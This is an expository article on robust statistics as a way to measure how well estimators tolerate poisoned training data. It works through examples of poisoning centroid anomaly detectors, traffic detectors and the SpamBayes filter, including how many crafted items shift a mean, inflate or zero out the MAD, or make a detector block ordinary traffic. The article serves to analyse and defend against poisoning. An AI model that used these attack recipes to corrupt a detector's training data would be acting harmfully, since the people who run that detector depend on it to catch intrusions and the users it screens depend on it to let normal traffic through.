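# Breakdown point and influence functions as measures of tolerance to poisoned training data

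## Detectors that learn from live traffic, and what it means to poison them

The breakdown point and the influence function measure how far bad data can distort a statistical result. Both come from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. The breakdown point is the share of bad data at which a result becomes useless, and the influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of bad data. Statisticians devised them with copying errors and faulty measurements in mind. In the 2000s, computer security researchers began applying them to poisoning, in which an attacker places items in a model's training set so that the trained model serves the attacker.

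Much of the early work on poisoning concerned anomaly detectors, which are programs that learn what normal data looks like and flag whatever lies too far from it. A company might run one on the requests that reach its web server, and a network operator might run one on the traffic crossing its links. Traditional virus scanners look for the signatures of known viruses, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes how computers stayed exposed for hours or days while anti-virus companies prepared the signature of a new one. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch one that nobody has seen before. But anyone who can influence its training data can shift what it treats as normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) described this as an invitation to attackers.

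### The simplest detector

A detector first turns each item of traffic into a list of numbers. Nelson helped build an email virus detector at Berkeley that represented each outgoing message with seven numbers, including the number of attached files, whether the message contained HTML, and how often the user had recently sent mail. Each message is then a point in a seven-dimensional space, and similar messages lie close together.

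The simplest way to describe "normal" in such a space is to take the average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, set out the method in two steps. From n training points x₁, …, xₙ the detector computes a centre

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and for each new item x it measures the distance ‖x − c‖. If the distance exceeds a threshold r, it flags the item. Normal traffic is whatever falls inside a ball of radius r around c. This is crude, but people have used it for intrusion detection, for wireless sensor networks and for vibration data from jet engines. The threshold is a compromise: a small r catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Operators commonly tune it on normal data that they held back from training, until the rate of false alarms is one they can live with.

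Suppose a detector measures a single number for each request, the length of one field in a web form. It has trained on 100 requests in which the field averaged 50 characters. With a threshold of 10, it accepts lengths from 40 to 60 characters, so it flags an attack that needs 65.

### Why detectors retrain on traffic that nobody has checked

If the operator could train the detector once, on data that someone had inspected, poisoning would be hard. The trouble is that normal traffic changes. The load on a network depends on the time of day, and the pattern of requests that programs make to an operating system depends on which applications are running. A detector with a fixed idea of normal would go stale, so operators retrain it, in some systems every week and in the extreme case after every item. For the centre of a growing data set the update is one line of arithmetic, with n now counting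 the new item x:

c′ = (1 − 1/n)c + (1/n)x

This is very easy to compute, but inspecting x by hand first would be laborious, and in practice nobody does it. The statistician Frank Hampel (1973) warned in *Robust Estimation* that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at. A detector that retrains itself on live traffic is a very clear example of this problem.

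Kloft and Laskov say that the attacker has "append" but not "write" access, terms borrowed from file permissions. Anyone can add to the training data by sending requests to a public web server. Changing the requests already stored there would require breaking into the machine, and an attacker who had done that would have less need to fool the detector. The same holds outside network traffic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a common type of classifier, gives the example of malware collections. Researchers gather training samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks, and an attacker can feed samples to both without access to the database.

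Lack of knowledge hinders an attacker less than lack of access. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current state of the trained model. This is plausible because an attacker who eavesdrops on the same application sees roughly the same traffic that the detector trained on, and can compute roughly the same centre.

### Getting an attack accepted, or getting normal traffic blocked

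Nelson illustrates an attacker's possible aims with two characters. A virus author wants the detector to let a virus through, which is a false negative. An unscrupulous merchant wants the detector to mistake a rival web store's customers for intruders and block them, which is a false positive.

In the web form example, the virus author needs the detector to accept 65 characters, so the centre has to rise from 50 to at least 55. Fifty harmless 65-character requests would raise it that far, provided they enter the training set. A single request of 1,050 characters would raise it further, to (5,000 + 1,050)/101, or about 59.9, leaving the attack only 5.1 characters from the centre. The same request would also serve the merchant's purpose, because every request of 49 characters or fewer would then lie more than 10 from the centre. If ordinary requests are spread evenly around 50, the detector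 would block about half of them.

A careful operator would discard flagged items before retraining, so the 1,050-character request would never be included in the average. The attacker would have to use items the detector accepts, which is slower.

In practice an attacker usually wants only one of these outcomes. A virus author does not want many false alarms, because they would send the operator looking for the cause. The merchant does not care whether any attack gets through. Nelson tested the merchant's kind of attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from a user's mail, with emails that contained whole dictionaries of words. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and misclassified so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. The attack took only 101 messages against a training set of 10,000.

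### Bad data as a mixture

To compare attacks and detectors in general, we can look at the distribution of the data instead of individual requests. An estimator, such as the mean or the median, is a rule that turns data into a number, vector or model. Hampel and other statisticians treat it as a function T whose input is a whole distribution F. The mean is T(F) = ∫ x dF(x), and the median is the point with half of F on either side. A finite sample of n points is also a distribution, with weight 1/n on each point, so T applies to it too. Bad data are then a change to F, and the damage is the difference between T after the change and T before it.

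The usual way to write the change is the contamination model. It assumes that the data come from

(1 − ε)F + εG

where F is the clean distribution, G is any distribution at all, and ε, the contamination fraction, is the share of the data that comes from the bad source. For the mean, the result follows in one step. If F has mean μ and G has mean ν, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εν, so contamination shifts the estimate by

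ε(ν − μ)

An attacker has to send more requests to increase ε, but can choose any ν unless something restricts it. Both attacks on the web form fit the formula. Fifty requests of 65 characters make ε one third and ν − μ equal to 15, which gives a shift of 5. One request of 1,050 characters makes ε equal to 1/101 and ν − μ equal to 1,000, which gives a shift of 9.9.

Those values of ε come from counting. If an attacker adds m poisoned items to n clean ones, the pooled sample has n + m items, and

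ε = m/(n + m)

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) traces this version, in which arbitrary values are added to a sample of good ones, to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. The contamination fraction is a share of all the data, clean and poisoned, so 50 poisoned items added to 100 clean ones make up a third of the data, not half. To reach a fraction ε against n clean items, an attacker must add m = nε/(1 − ε) poisoned ones. With 10,000 clean items, reaching 10% takes 1,112 poisoned items and reaching 50% takes 10,000. The SpamBayes attacker needed 101 out of 10,101, or 1%.

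The mixture also suits an attacker with append access, because the clean part F stays intact and only loses weight. However, the mixture treats bad items as independent of the particular clean items in the sample, while an eavesdropper can choose bad items after seeing the clean data. The 1983 version accounts for this by fixing the clean sample and allowing the added values to be the worst possible for that sample.

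### Why statisticians already assumed the worst

These ideas came from statisticians studying errors and extreme observations, not attackers. Simon Newcomb was already using mixtures of normal distributions to describe measurement errors in 1886 (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*), and John Tukey made the idea important in a 1960 paper. According to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), Tukey's mentor Charles Winsor distrusted extreme observations, other statisticians disagreed about how much they mattered, and Tukey wanted facts to settle the argument. His test case was the mixture (1 − ε)N(0,1) + εN(0,9), a standard normal distribution with a small fraction ε of observations drawn from a normal three times as wide.

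When data are exactly normally distributed, the standard deviation is the best measure of spread, and the average absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient. Hampel reports that contaminating 0.0018 of the data, fewer than two items in a thousand, is enough to reverse this ranking.

Tukey had specified the distribution of the bad data, but Huber, in 1964, left it unknown and looked for the estimator that would do best in the worst case. His central result still required the bad data to be symmetric around the centre, so that they made the estimate less precise without shifting it to one side. An attacker would try to shift it, and the later measures drop the symmetry requirement.

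Hampel's catalogue of gross errors shows why it made sense to assume a malicious G even when the errors were accidental. The catalogue includes wrong decimal points, copying mistakes and measurements of the wrong thing. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule rather than the exception. Nobody knows what distribution such mistakes follow, and many are impossible to spot afterwards. A method tuned to one guess about G could fail badly if that guess is wrong, whereas a guarantee that holds for every G doesn't require a guess.

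So security researchers could adopt the mathematics nearly unchanged. The worst case arguably fits their problem better than it fit the original one, because an attacker looks for the most damaging value, while a copying error hits it only by accident. But Nelson warns that researchers learn little about how a system fares against realistic adversaries by studying an all-powerful one, and that doing so may make learning from data look more hopeless than it is.

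### A share of items is not a share of traffic

The contamination fraction is a share of data items, but several of the best-known poisoning experiments measure the attack by traffic volume, which can give a very different number.

The difference comes from what counts as an item. Detectors on a backbone network, the long-distance links that connect cities, look at traffic totals rather than individual requests. In the data that Nelson used, one item is a list of how much traffic crossed each link in a five-minute window, and a week of training data has 2,016 such windows. An attacker can send chaff, extra traffic whose only purpose is to distort the training data, but cannot delay or discard anyone else's traffic. Chaff raises the totals in existing windows without creating new items, so Nelson speaks of altering data rather than inserting it. If chaff reaches k windows, the share of bad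 items is k/2,016 rather than m/(n + m).

Yet the experiments state attack size as the rise in average traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) plots the false negative rate, the share of real attacks that the detector fails to flag, against this rise, and Nelson does the same. "10% chaff" means that average traffic rose by a tenth, so the attacker sent one eleventh of the new total. It doesn't specify how many windows contain chaff. In Nelson's simplest scheme, the attacker adds a constant amount at random times, which changes roughly half of the windows. At 10% chaff, about 50% of the items are therefore bad, each with extra traffic equal to about a fifth of the average. Putting the same chaff into a single window would reduce the share of bad items to 0.05%, but that window would have to carry about 200 times its usual traffic, which may exceed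 the capacity of real links.

The percentage of bad data an estimator tolerates is not directly comparable to the percentage of chaff in an attack, such as 10%. The contamination model also allows a bad item to take any value, while chaff can only raise a window's total above what other users sent.

### How large can ε be before the attacker controls the model?

The answer depends on what "control" means. For the breakdown point, it means that the attacker can push the estimate as far as they like. The influence function instead measures the damage per unit of contamination when there is hardly any. A security engineer often wants something in between, namely the amount of contamination that causes one particular failure. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples that an attacker should expect to need against several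 common detectors. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define the smallest contamination fraction that moves an estimate by a prescribed amount. For the web form detector, the prescribed amount is five characters, and without any screening of the training data, one poisoned item in 101 is enough to move the estimate that far.

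## The breakdown point: the share of bad data that makes an estimate useless

The web form detector was easy to poison because it used a mean, and more training data would not have fixed this. Even with a million clean requests, a single request could move the mean by five characters or five thousand, if the server accepted one long enough. Some other estimators fail only when a substantial share of the data is bad. The breakdown point, written ε*, is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far or make it meaningless.

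### Where the definition came from

In 1967, J. L. Hodges published a paper on the "tolerance of extreme values" of location estimates, which estimate the centre of the data. Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a doctoral thesis a year later. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled that Hodges had clearly inspired the idea, although Hodges's concept was more limited and his paper did not use the term "breakdown point".

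Much of the thesis was about approximating the effect of a tiny amount of contamination by a straight line. An approximation of this kind gets worse as the contamination grows, and Hampel wanted some indication of how far it would stay useful. The simplest one was the distance to the nearest pole, meaning the point where a function shoots off to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. In the notation of the contamination model, ε* is the smallest ε for which

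sup |T((1 − ε)F + εG) − T(F)| = ∞

where the supremum (sup) is taken over every possible bad distribution G. The version in Hampel's *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971) covers more than mixtures. It uses the Prokhorov distance, which treats two distributions as close if a few items are wildly wrong, and also if many items are slightly off, as happens with rounding.

Those definitions describe a whole distribution. Donoho and Huber's 1983 paper made a version for finite samples standard, and it needs only counting. Suppose an attacker may replace k of n clean items with any values at all. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, write the replacement breakdown point as

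ε* = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞}

where x is the clean sample and x′ is any sample that differs from it in at most k items. In the addition version, the breakdown point is m/(n + m) for the smallest number m of added items that can push the estimate to infinity.

The addition definition, which counts bad points added to a clean sample, matches an attacker who can append data. The replacement definition, which counts good points swapped for bad ones, is closer to chaff. Hampel never saw a need for one official finite-sample definition because he thought different problems require different ones.

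### Ten traffic readings

Suppose a detector learns what is normal on a network link from ten readings, in megabits per second:

41, 44, 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 54, 56, 59

The mean is 50, and so is the median, halfway between the two middle values. The trimmed mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest readings and averages the other six, is also 50. An attacker then starts replacing readings with 10,000.

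Replacing the 59 alone raises the mean to 1,044. A larger replacement would raise it further, without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/10.

The trimmed mean withstands two bad values. If both are enormous, trimming removes them and the estimate is an average of clean readings. If three are enormous, one remains among the six values being averaged. For example, replacing 54, 56 and 59 with 10,000 each gives (46 + 48 + 49 + 51 + 52 + 10,000)/6, or about 1,708. The breakdown point is therefore 3/10.

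The median withstands four bad readings. However the attacker changes them, the two middle values still lie between the smallest and largest clean readings. The attacker does the most damage by replacing the four lowest readings with high values, which moves the median to 57.5. With five bad readings, one of the two middle values is bad, and the median becomes (49 + 10,000)/2, or 5,024.5. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10.

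The median fails suddenly. Davies and Gather's *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (2005) describes a game with 20 values from a standard normal distribution, in which a player changes one value at a time until the median reaches 100. The only strategy is to move values about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still near zero, and the tenth raises it to about 100.

Authors also differ on whether to report the smallest share of bad data that breaks an estimate or the largest share it can withstand. Davies and Gather report the smallest. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, and Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, report the largest, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 and the median of ten readings a breakdown point of 4/10. The two conventions always differ by 1/n, which is 10% for ten readings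 and about 0.05% for a week of 2,016 windows. From here on, ε* means the smallest share that breaks the estimate.

| Estimate | Smallest share that breaks it (replacement) | Largest share it survives (replacement) | Smallest share that breaks it (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/10 | 0 | 1/11 |
| Mean without the two lowest and two highest | 3/10 | 2/10 | 3/13 |
| Median | 5/10 | 4/10 | 10/20 |

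As the sample grows, the conventions converge. The mean's breakdown point goes to zero and the median's to one half. A mean that trims a share α of the data from each end has a breakdown point of α.

Accidental outliers are usually much milder than this. In the 1973 survey, Hampel reanalysed ten measurements of how much longer patients slept on one drug than on another, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normal data. One value, 4.6, lay far from the rest and distorted the mean, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. The mean was 1.58, but it fell to 1.40 without the lowest and highest values, and the median was 1.30.

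### Spread can break upwards or downwards

A detector also needs a threshold, and a simple choice is a multiple of the spread of the training data. Suppose it flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. The ten clean readings have a standard deviation of 5.5, so the detector accepts readings from about 33 to 67.

Replacing the 59 with 10,000 raises the mean to 1,044 and the standard deviation to about 3,147. The detector now accepts readings up to about 10,500, including the bad one. No single reading out of ten can fail this test, however large it is, because one value in a sample of n lies at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for n = 10. A detector that screened its own training data by this rule would therefore keep the poisoned value.

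The median absolute deviation (MAD) is much harder to break. The ten readings are 9, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 away from their median, and the median of these distances is 4. For normal data the MAD is about 0.6745 times the standard deviation, so the lecture notes divide the MAD by 0.6745 to make the two comparable. Three times 4/0.6745 is 17.8, so the detector accepts readings from about 32 to 68, almost the same range as before.

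Four bad readings cannot raise the MAD above 18, because the median stays between 41 and 59 and all six clean readings lie within 18 of it. Five readings of 10,000 raise the MAD to 4,975.5, and larger values would raise both the MAD and the detector's threshold without limit. The detector would then accept everything, which is what the virus author wants.

The attacker can also shrink the MAD to zero. If the attacker changes five readings to exactly 49 and leaves the clean 49 alone, six of the ten readings are identical. The median is then 49, and most of the distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero. The detector now flags every reading that is not exactly 49, which suits the merchant. Software that takes the lower of the two middle values, instead of averaging them, gives a MAD of zero with four bad readings. The standard deviation is far harder to shrink to zero than to inflate, because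 it is zero only if all ten readings are equal, which would take nine bad readings.

Davies and Gather count a spread of zero as a "ruinous downfall" because statisticians often divide by the spread. To treat zero and infinite spreads alike, they measure the change from a spread s₁ to a spread s₂ by |log(s₁/s₂)|. On this scale, zero and infinity are both infinitely far from any positive, finite value.

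Identical readings in the clean data make the downward attack easier. If Δ is the largest share of the clean data that sits on a single value, Davies and Gather give the MAD a breakdown point of 1/2 − Δ, or zero if that is negative. If a link is idle 40% of the time and those readings are all zero, an attacker needs only about another 10% of the data to bring the MAD to zero. If the link is idle more than half the time, the MAD is zero even without an attacker.

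Davies and Gather propose a modified MAD that widens the interval around the median until it contains at least (1 + Δ′)/2 of the data, where Δ′ is the largest share of the data at any single value inside the interval. Its breakdown point is about (1 − Δ)/2, which is 30% for the idle link. They prove that no measure of spread that rescales with its data can have a higher breakdown point.

### Why one half is the limit for location

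If every reading rises by 7, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median all rise by 7. Statisticians call such estimates translation equivariant. Replacing half the data can make any such estimate useless. Oja (2005), a reply to Davies and Gather with the same title as Hampel's reply, proves this in essentially one equation. For the ten readings, the proof goes as follows.

1. Raise the first five readings by some amount c and leave the other five alone. Call this sample A.
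2. Go back to the clean readings, leave the first five alone and lower the other five by c. Call this sample B.
3. Adding c to every reading in B gives A. The estimate moves with its data, so T(A) − T(B) = c.
4. Now suppose that five bad readings could never move the estimate by more than some distance M. Both A and B differ from the clean sample in five readings, so T(A) and T(B) would each lie within M of the clean estimate, and within 2M of each other.
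5. But c can be any number. If c is 3M, then T(A) and T(B) are 3M apart, which contradicts step 4.

So no such M exists, and five bad readings can move the estimate without limit. With 11 readings, one of the two samples has six changed readings and the other has five, so six bad readings are always enough to do this. The general upper bound on the breakdown point is (n + 1)/2 rounded down, divided by n. For odd n this is slightly over one half, and it approaches one half as n grows.

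The same argument works for an attacker who can only add data. The attacker adds a copy of every clean item with c added to it, which takes as many poisoned items as clean ones. The pool then contains two groups of identical shape, and nothing in the data shows which one is clean.

Rousseeuw (2005) replied that statisticians had known this limit since Donoho's work of 1982, and that it cannot be lowered, because the median attains it. A family of M-estimators also attains it. An M-estimator of location is a value t that solves Σψ(xᵢ − t) = 0, where the function ψ sets how strongly each item pulls on the estimate. The choice ψ(u) = u gives the mean. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that the breakdown point is one half whenever ψ never decreases, has a maximum and treats both directions alike. Capping each item's pull is therefore enough to attain the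 limit, and a designer can choose among these estimators on other grounds, such as accuracy on clean data.

Reaching one half is harder when each item is a list of numbers. Hampel credits Ricardo Maronna with essentially showing, in 1976, that the limit is one divided by the number of dimensions for well-behaved estimators that also adjust to rotation and stretching of the data, a property called equivariance. For emails described by seven numbers, that would be about 14%. Statisticians later built estimators that keep these properties and get close to one half, but Hampel calls them "pathological" and thinks giving up exact equivariance is more reasonable. Gross errors often affect one coordinate at a time, so they lack this symmetry anyway.

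### Does the limit depend on bad data or on equivariance?

The proof depends mainly on step 3, which describes how the estimate behaves when someone shifts all the readings, and contains little about bad data. Davies and Gather base their objection on this. They argue that breakdown points have been useful for location, spread and regression because those problems have a natural equivariance requirement, and that attempts to extend the concept to other problems have not won general acceptance for lack of such a requirement.

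Without that requirement, the limit disappears. An estimator that returns 50 whatever the data can never move, so its breakdown point is 1. That one is obviously useless, but Davies and Gather also give a more sensible construction, originally for a regression problem. Take any estimate T and clip it:

T′ = max{−n, min{n, T}}

For a given sample size n, the clipped estimate T′ always lies between −n and n, so no amount of bad data can send it to infinity. As n grows, the clipping stops affecting the estimate on clean data, and T′ becomes as accurate there as T. Davies and Gather knew of no proof, for any problem without equivariance, that the best breakdown point for a class of reasonable estimators is below 1.

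This matters for detectors because their data often have a natural range. If the link in the example can carry at most 1,000 megabits per second, every reading lies between 0 and 1,000, and so does the mean. Taken literally, the definition then gives the mean a breakdown point of 1. But one reading at full capacity moves the mean from 50 to 144, so the literal definition isn't a useful measure of this detector's tolerance to bad data.

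The replies printed with the paper mostly accepted the mathematics but disagreed about what to do with it. Xuming He (2005) used the same clipping trick to argue that statisticians should follow the intent of the definition rather than its exact wording. He would suspect that anyone who claimed to have found an estimator with a breakdown point of 1 had misused the concept. He suggested that for a classification tree, a program that sorts items through a series of questions, breakdown could mean doing no better than a random guess. That standard seems much closer to what a security engineer needs, because a detector can become useless while every number inside it stays finite.

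Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed to define breakdown as a loss of information about the clean data. They considered a series in which each reading is θ times the previous one plus random noise. If a share p of the readings has outliers of size ζ in either direction, the usual least-squares estimate of θ becomes

θ / (1 + p(1 − θ²)ζ²)

With θ = 0.8, 5% outliers and ζ equal to 20 standard deviations of the noise, the estimate is about 0.1. Larger outliers push it to zero, whatever the value of θ. Although zero is in the middle of the possible range, the estimate no longer carries information about the traffic.

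Davies and Gather rejected Genton and Lucas's definition because it doesn't account for how wrong the estimate is. They gave the example of a law that makes German insurers use a life expectancy of 75 for all men. That number contains no information from the insurers' data, so it counts as broken under the definition, but the insurers could tolerate it. A legal value of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from how long men actually live. Oja offered another information-based definition, but it doesn't give a detector's operator a reliable number either. Under it, an estimate breaks when the set of values that bad data can produce no longer depends on the clean data. Oddly, this gives the mean of traffic readings a breakdown point of 1. Traffic cannot be negative, so even if nine of ten readings are bad, the mean is at least a tenth of the clean one, and the set of possible values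 still depends on that reading.

Davies and Gather also argued that the limit is fragile even where equivariance holds. The proof needs the bad half of the data to be an exact shifted copy of the good half. They compared two samples, in which λ is a very large number:

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

Every translation equivariant estimate breaks down on the first sample. On the second, one can design an estimate that detects the exact pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and follows the clean readings. Hampel guessed that such an estimate would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under the Prokhorov distance, which allows for rounding. Rousseeuw replied that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad sample is enough to establish it. Rousseeuw seems clearly right for poisoning, because an attacker who eavesdrops on the traffic can record clean items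 and send shifted copies, creating exactly the sample that the proof requires.

Tyler (2005) warned against reading the breakdown point as the proportion of bad data that a method can tolerate. Some M-estimators give no weight to distant values, because ψ returns to zero far from the centre. Tyler simulated data with 80% of the values from a standard normal distribution and 20% packed tightly around 5. With a narrow window of values, the estimate fell in the tight 20%, and moving that cluster to infinity would have moved the estimate to infinity too. With a wide enough window, even a cluster of 45% would not have broken the estimator. If the bad values are scattered instead of clustered, these estimators can withstand 99% contamination, but a defender cannot rely on that figure because an attacker can choose to send a cluster. Tyler also noted that the directions PCA finds need a separate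 definition of breakdown, since an angle cannot go to infinity.

In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather conceded that they had not proved breakdown to be meaningless without equivariance. They said only that every example they knew had some defect: a breakdown point of 1 was attainable, the word "breakdown" did not fit what happened, or the definition itself was inadequate. For such problems, they suggested comparing estimators by how far a given amount of contamination moves them, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

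## The influence function and gross-error sensitivity: the effect of a little bad data

The breakdown point doesn't measure how much damage a smaller share of bad data does. The median and many other M-estimators have a breakdown point of one half, but a single bad reading moves some of them further than others. Hampel's influence function measures this effect as the rate at which an estimate changes when someone places a vanishing share of the data at one chosen point.

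### A derivative with a distribution as its input

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. An ordinary derivative gives the rate at which a function changes as its input changes. Here the input is a whole distribution, so the definition also has to specify how the distribution changes:

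IF(z; T, F) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_z) − T(F)] / ε, as ε → 0

As before, F is the clean distribution and T is the estimator. Δ_z is the distribution with all its mass at z, so the formula uses the contamination model with every bad item at z. The numerator is the shift in the estimate, and dividing by ε gives the shift per unit of contamination.

A graph of the influence function against z shows which values would do the most harm. If the function equals 3 at some z, placing 1% of the data there shifts the estimate by about 0.03.

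Contamination at z shifts the mean by ε(z − μ), by the earlier formula with ν = z, so

IF(z) = z − μ

This has no upper limit, because z can be as large as the attacker likes.

Let m be the median of the clean data, and let f(m) be the density of the clean data at m, which measures how tightly they cluster there. Suppose the attacker places a share ε of the data at some point z above m.

1. The new median m′ has half of the mixture below it. All the bad data lie above it, so (1 − ε)F(m′) = 1/2.
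2. Therefore F(m′) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which is about 1/2 + ε/2 for small ε. The median has to move up past another ε/2 of the clean data.
3. Near m, moving up by a distance s passes a share f(m)·s of the clean data. The median therefore moves by about ε/(2f(m)).

Dividing by ε gives 1/(2f(m)). If z is below m, the sign changes, so

IF(z) = sign(z − m) / (2f(m))

The distance from z to the median doesn't appear in the formula. For standard normal data, f(m) is 0.399, so the influence is 1.25 for any value above the median and −1.25 for any value below it.

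### Adding one reading to a small sample

The finite-sample counterpart is the sensitivity curve. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, defines it as the change from adding one item z to a sample of n, multiplied by n + 1:

SC(z) = (n + 1)[T(x₁, …, xₙ, z) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

This is the influence function's formula with the sample in place of F and with ε = 1/(n + 1). Under reasonable conditions, it approaches the influence function as the sample grows.

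The ten traffic readings used earlier (41, 44, 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 54, 56 and 59) have a mean and a median of 50. Adding an eleventh reading, z = 10,000, raises the mean by about 904.5, to 954.5. Multiplying the shift by 11 gives a sensitivity of 9,950, which is exactly z − 50. The same reading raises the median by only 1, to 51, because the median is now the sixth of eleven sorted readings. The median's sensitivity is therefore 11. It would be the same for any added reading of 51 or more, and −11 for any reading of 49 or less.

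The median's sensitivity depends entirely on the gap between the two middle readings, 49 and 51. A wider gap would let one extra reading move the median further. The density appears in the formula because gaps are wide where data are sparse. An attacker who can choose which detector to poison would do better to pick one whose median lies where readings are sparse, such as between those typical of quiet night-time traffic and those typical of busy daytime traffic.

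### M-estimators and their influence

An M-estimate is a value t that solves Σψ(xᵢ − t) = 0, where ψ(xᵢ − t) is the pull of item xᵢ on the estimate. It usually also minimises a total loss Σρ(xᵢ − t), with ψ as the slope of ρ. Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. The M stands for "maximum-likelihood type", because some choices of ρ give the maximum likelihood estimate.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. Its ψ(u) equals u when u is between −k and k, and stays at −k or k beyond that. Items near the estimate therefore affect it in proportion to their distance, as with the mean, while distant items all affect it equally strongly, as with the median.

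The influence function of an M-estimator comes from balancing these pulls. On clean data they cancel at T(F). Bad data at z add a pull of about εψ(z − T(F)). If the estimate then moves by s, the average pull of the clean data changes by about s times the expected slope of ψ, in the opposite direction. The two balance when

s = εψ(z − T(F)) / E[ψ′(X − T(F))]

and dividing by ε gives the influence function:

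IF(z) = ψ(z − T(F)) / E[ψ′(X − T(F))]

So the influence function has the same shape as ψ, and a designer who caps ψ also caps the influence. (For the median, ψ jumps and has no ordinary slope at the jump. The slope of the average pull takes its place and leads back to the earlier formula.)

The cap k is in units of spread, so the operator has to estimate the spread first. The CommIT group at TU Berlin, in an online textbook chapter, recommends the rescaled MAD and warns against applying k to raw data. For the ten readings, the rescaled MAD is 4/0.6745, or 5.93, so k = 1.345 caps each pull at about 8. A reading of 10,000 then pulls with a strength of 8 instead of 9,950. The clean readings 41 and 59 pull at the cap and cancel. If the estimate rises by 1, the other eight clean readings each pull back by 1, for a total of 8. This balances the bad reading, so Huber's estimate rises from 50 to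 about 51.

Using the standard deviation instead would remove most of this protection. With the 10,000 included, the standard deviation is about 3,000, which raises the cap to about 4,035 and the estimate to roughly 450.

### Gross-error sensitivity and the price of lowering it

Hampel summarised the influence function by its worst case. The gross-error sensitivity is

γ* = sup |IF(z)|

where the supremum is over every point z. It is the damage per unit of contamination when the attacker picks the most harmful value. For an M-estimator it is the largest value of |ψ| divided by the expected slope. Huber's ψ with k = 1.345 has slope 1 on the 82.1% of standard normal data that lie within the cap and slope 0 elsewhere, so γ* = 1.345/0.821, or about 1.64.

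A low γ* is easy to get if precision doesn't matter. An estimator that always returns 50 has a γ* of zero. Statisticians therefore consider γ* together with an estimator's efficiency, which is the best possible estimator's variance on clean data divided by the estimator's own. The median's efficiency on normal data is 64%, so it needs 100 clean readings to be as precise as the mean is with 64.

The influence function also gives an estimator's efficiency. On a large clean sample, the error of an estimate is approximately the average influence of its items, so its variance is approximately E[IF(X)²]/n. For standard normal data, E[IF(X)²] is 1 for the mean. For the median, every item has an influence of either +1.25 or −1.25, so E[IF(X)²] is 1.57. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 1/1.57, or 64%.

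The table gives γ* and efficiency for standard normal data, and breakdown points for large samples. Most of the figures come from Rousseeuw's (2019) lecture slides, *Robust Statistics, Part 1*. The γ* values for the median and Huber's estimator follow from the formulas above.

| Estimator | Estimates | γ* | Efficiency on clean data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Centre | Infinite | 100% | 0% |
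| Median | Centre | 1.25 | 64% | 50% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | Centre | 1.64 | 95% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | Spread | Infinite | 100% | 0% |
| Rescaled MAD | Spread | 1.17 | 37% | 50% |
| Rescaled interquartile range | Spread | 1.17 | 37% | 25% |
| Qn | Spread | 2.07 | 82% | 50% |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. Qn, which Rousseeuw and Croux proposed in 1993, takes a value about a quarter of the way up the sorted list of distances between all pairs of items. γ* is in units of the data's standard deviation, so the median's 1.25 is about 6.9 megabits per second for normal traffic with a standard deviation of 5.5 megabits per second.

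Huber's estimator looks like the best choice for the centre in most cases. The median's worst-case influence is about a quarter lower, but its efficiency is 31 percentage points lower. The choice for spread is less clear. A small amount of bad data affects the MAD less than it affects Qn, but a detector that sets its threshold with the MAD needs more than twice as much clean data to reach the same precision.

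### Hampel's optimality problem

Hampel asked which estimator has the smallest variance on clean data among those with γ* at most c. The variance and γ* both depend only on the influence function, so the problem is to minimise E[IF(X)²] while keeping |IF(z)| ≤ c everywhere. Nagy proves the solution for the general case. For the centre of standard normal data, the argument simplifies to three steps.

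1. If all the clean data shift by a small amount, the estimate has to shift by the same amount. For normal data this requires E[IF(X)·X] = 1.
2. For any constant a, E[(aX − IF(X))²] = a² − 2a + E[IF(X)²]. Only the last term depends on the choice of estimator. Minimising the variance is therefore the same as bringing the influence function as close as possible to the straight line aX.
3. Under the cap, the closest function is the line itself wherever it lies between −c and c, and a flat line at −c or c elsewhere. This is the influence function of Huber's estimator, with a set so that step 1 holds.

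This is also the estimator from Huber's 1964 worst-case result, but Hampel's route doesn't require symmetric contamination.

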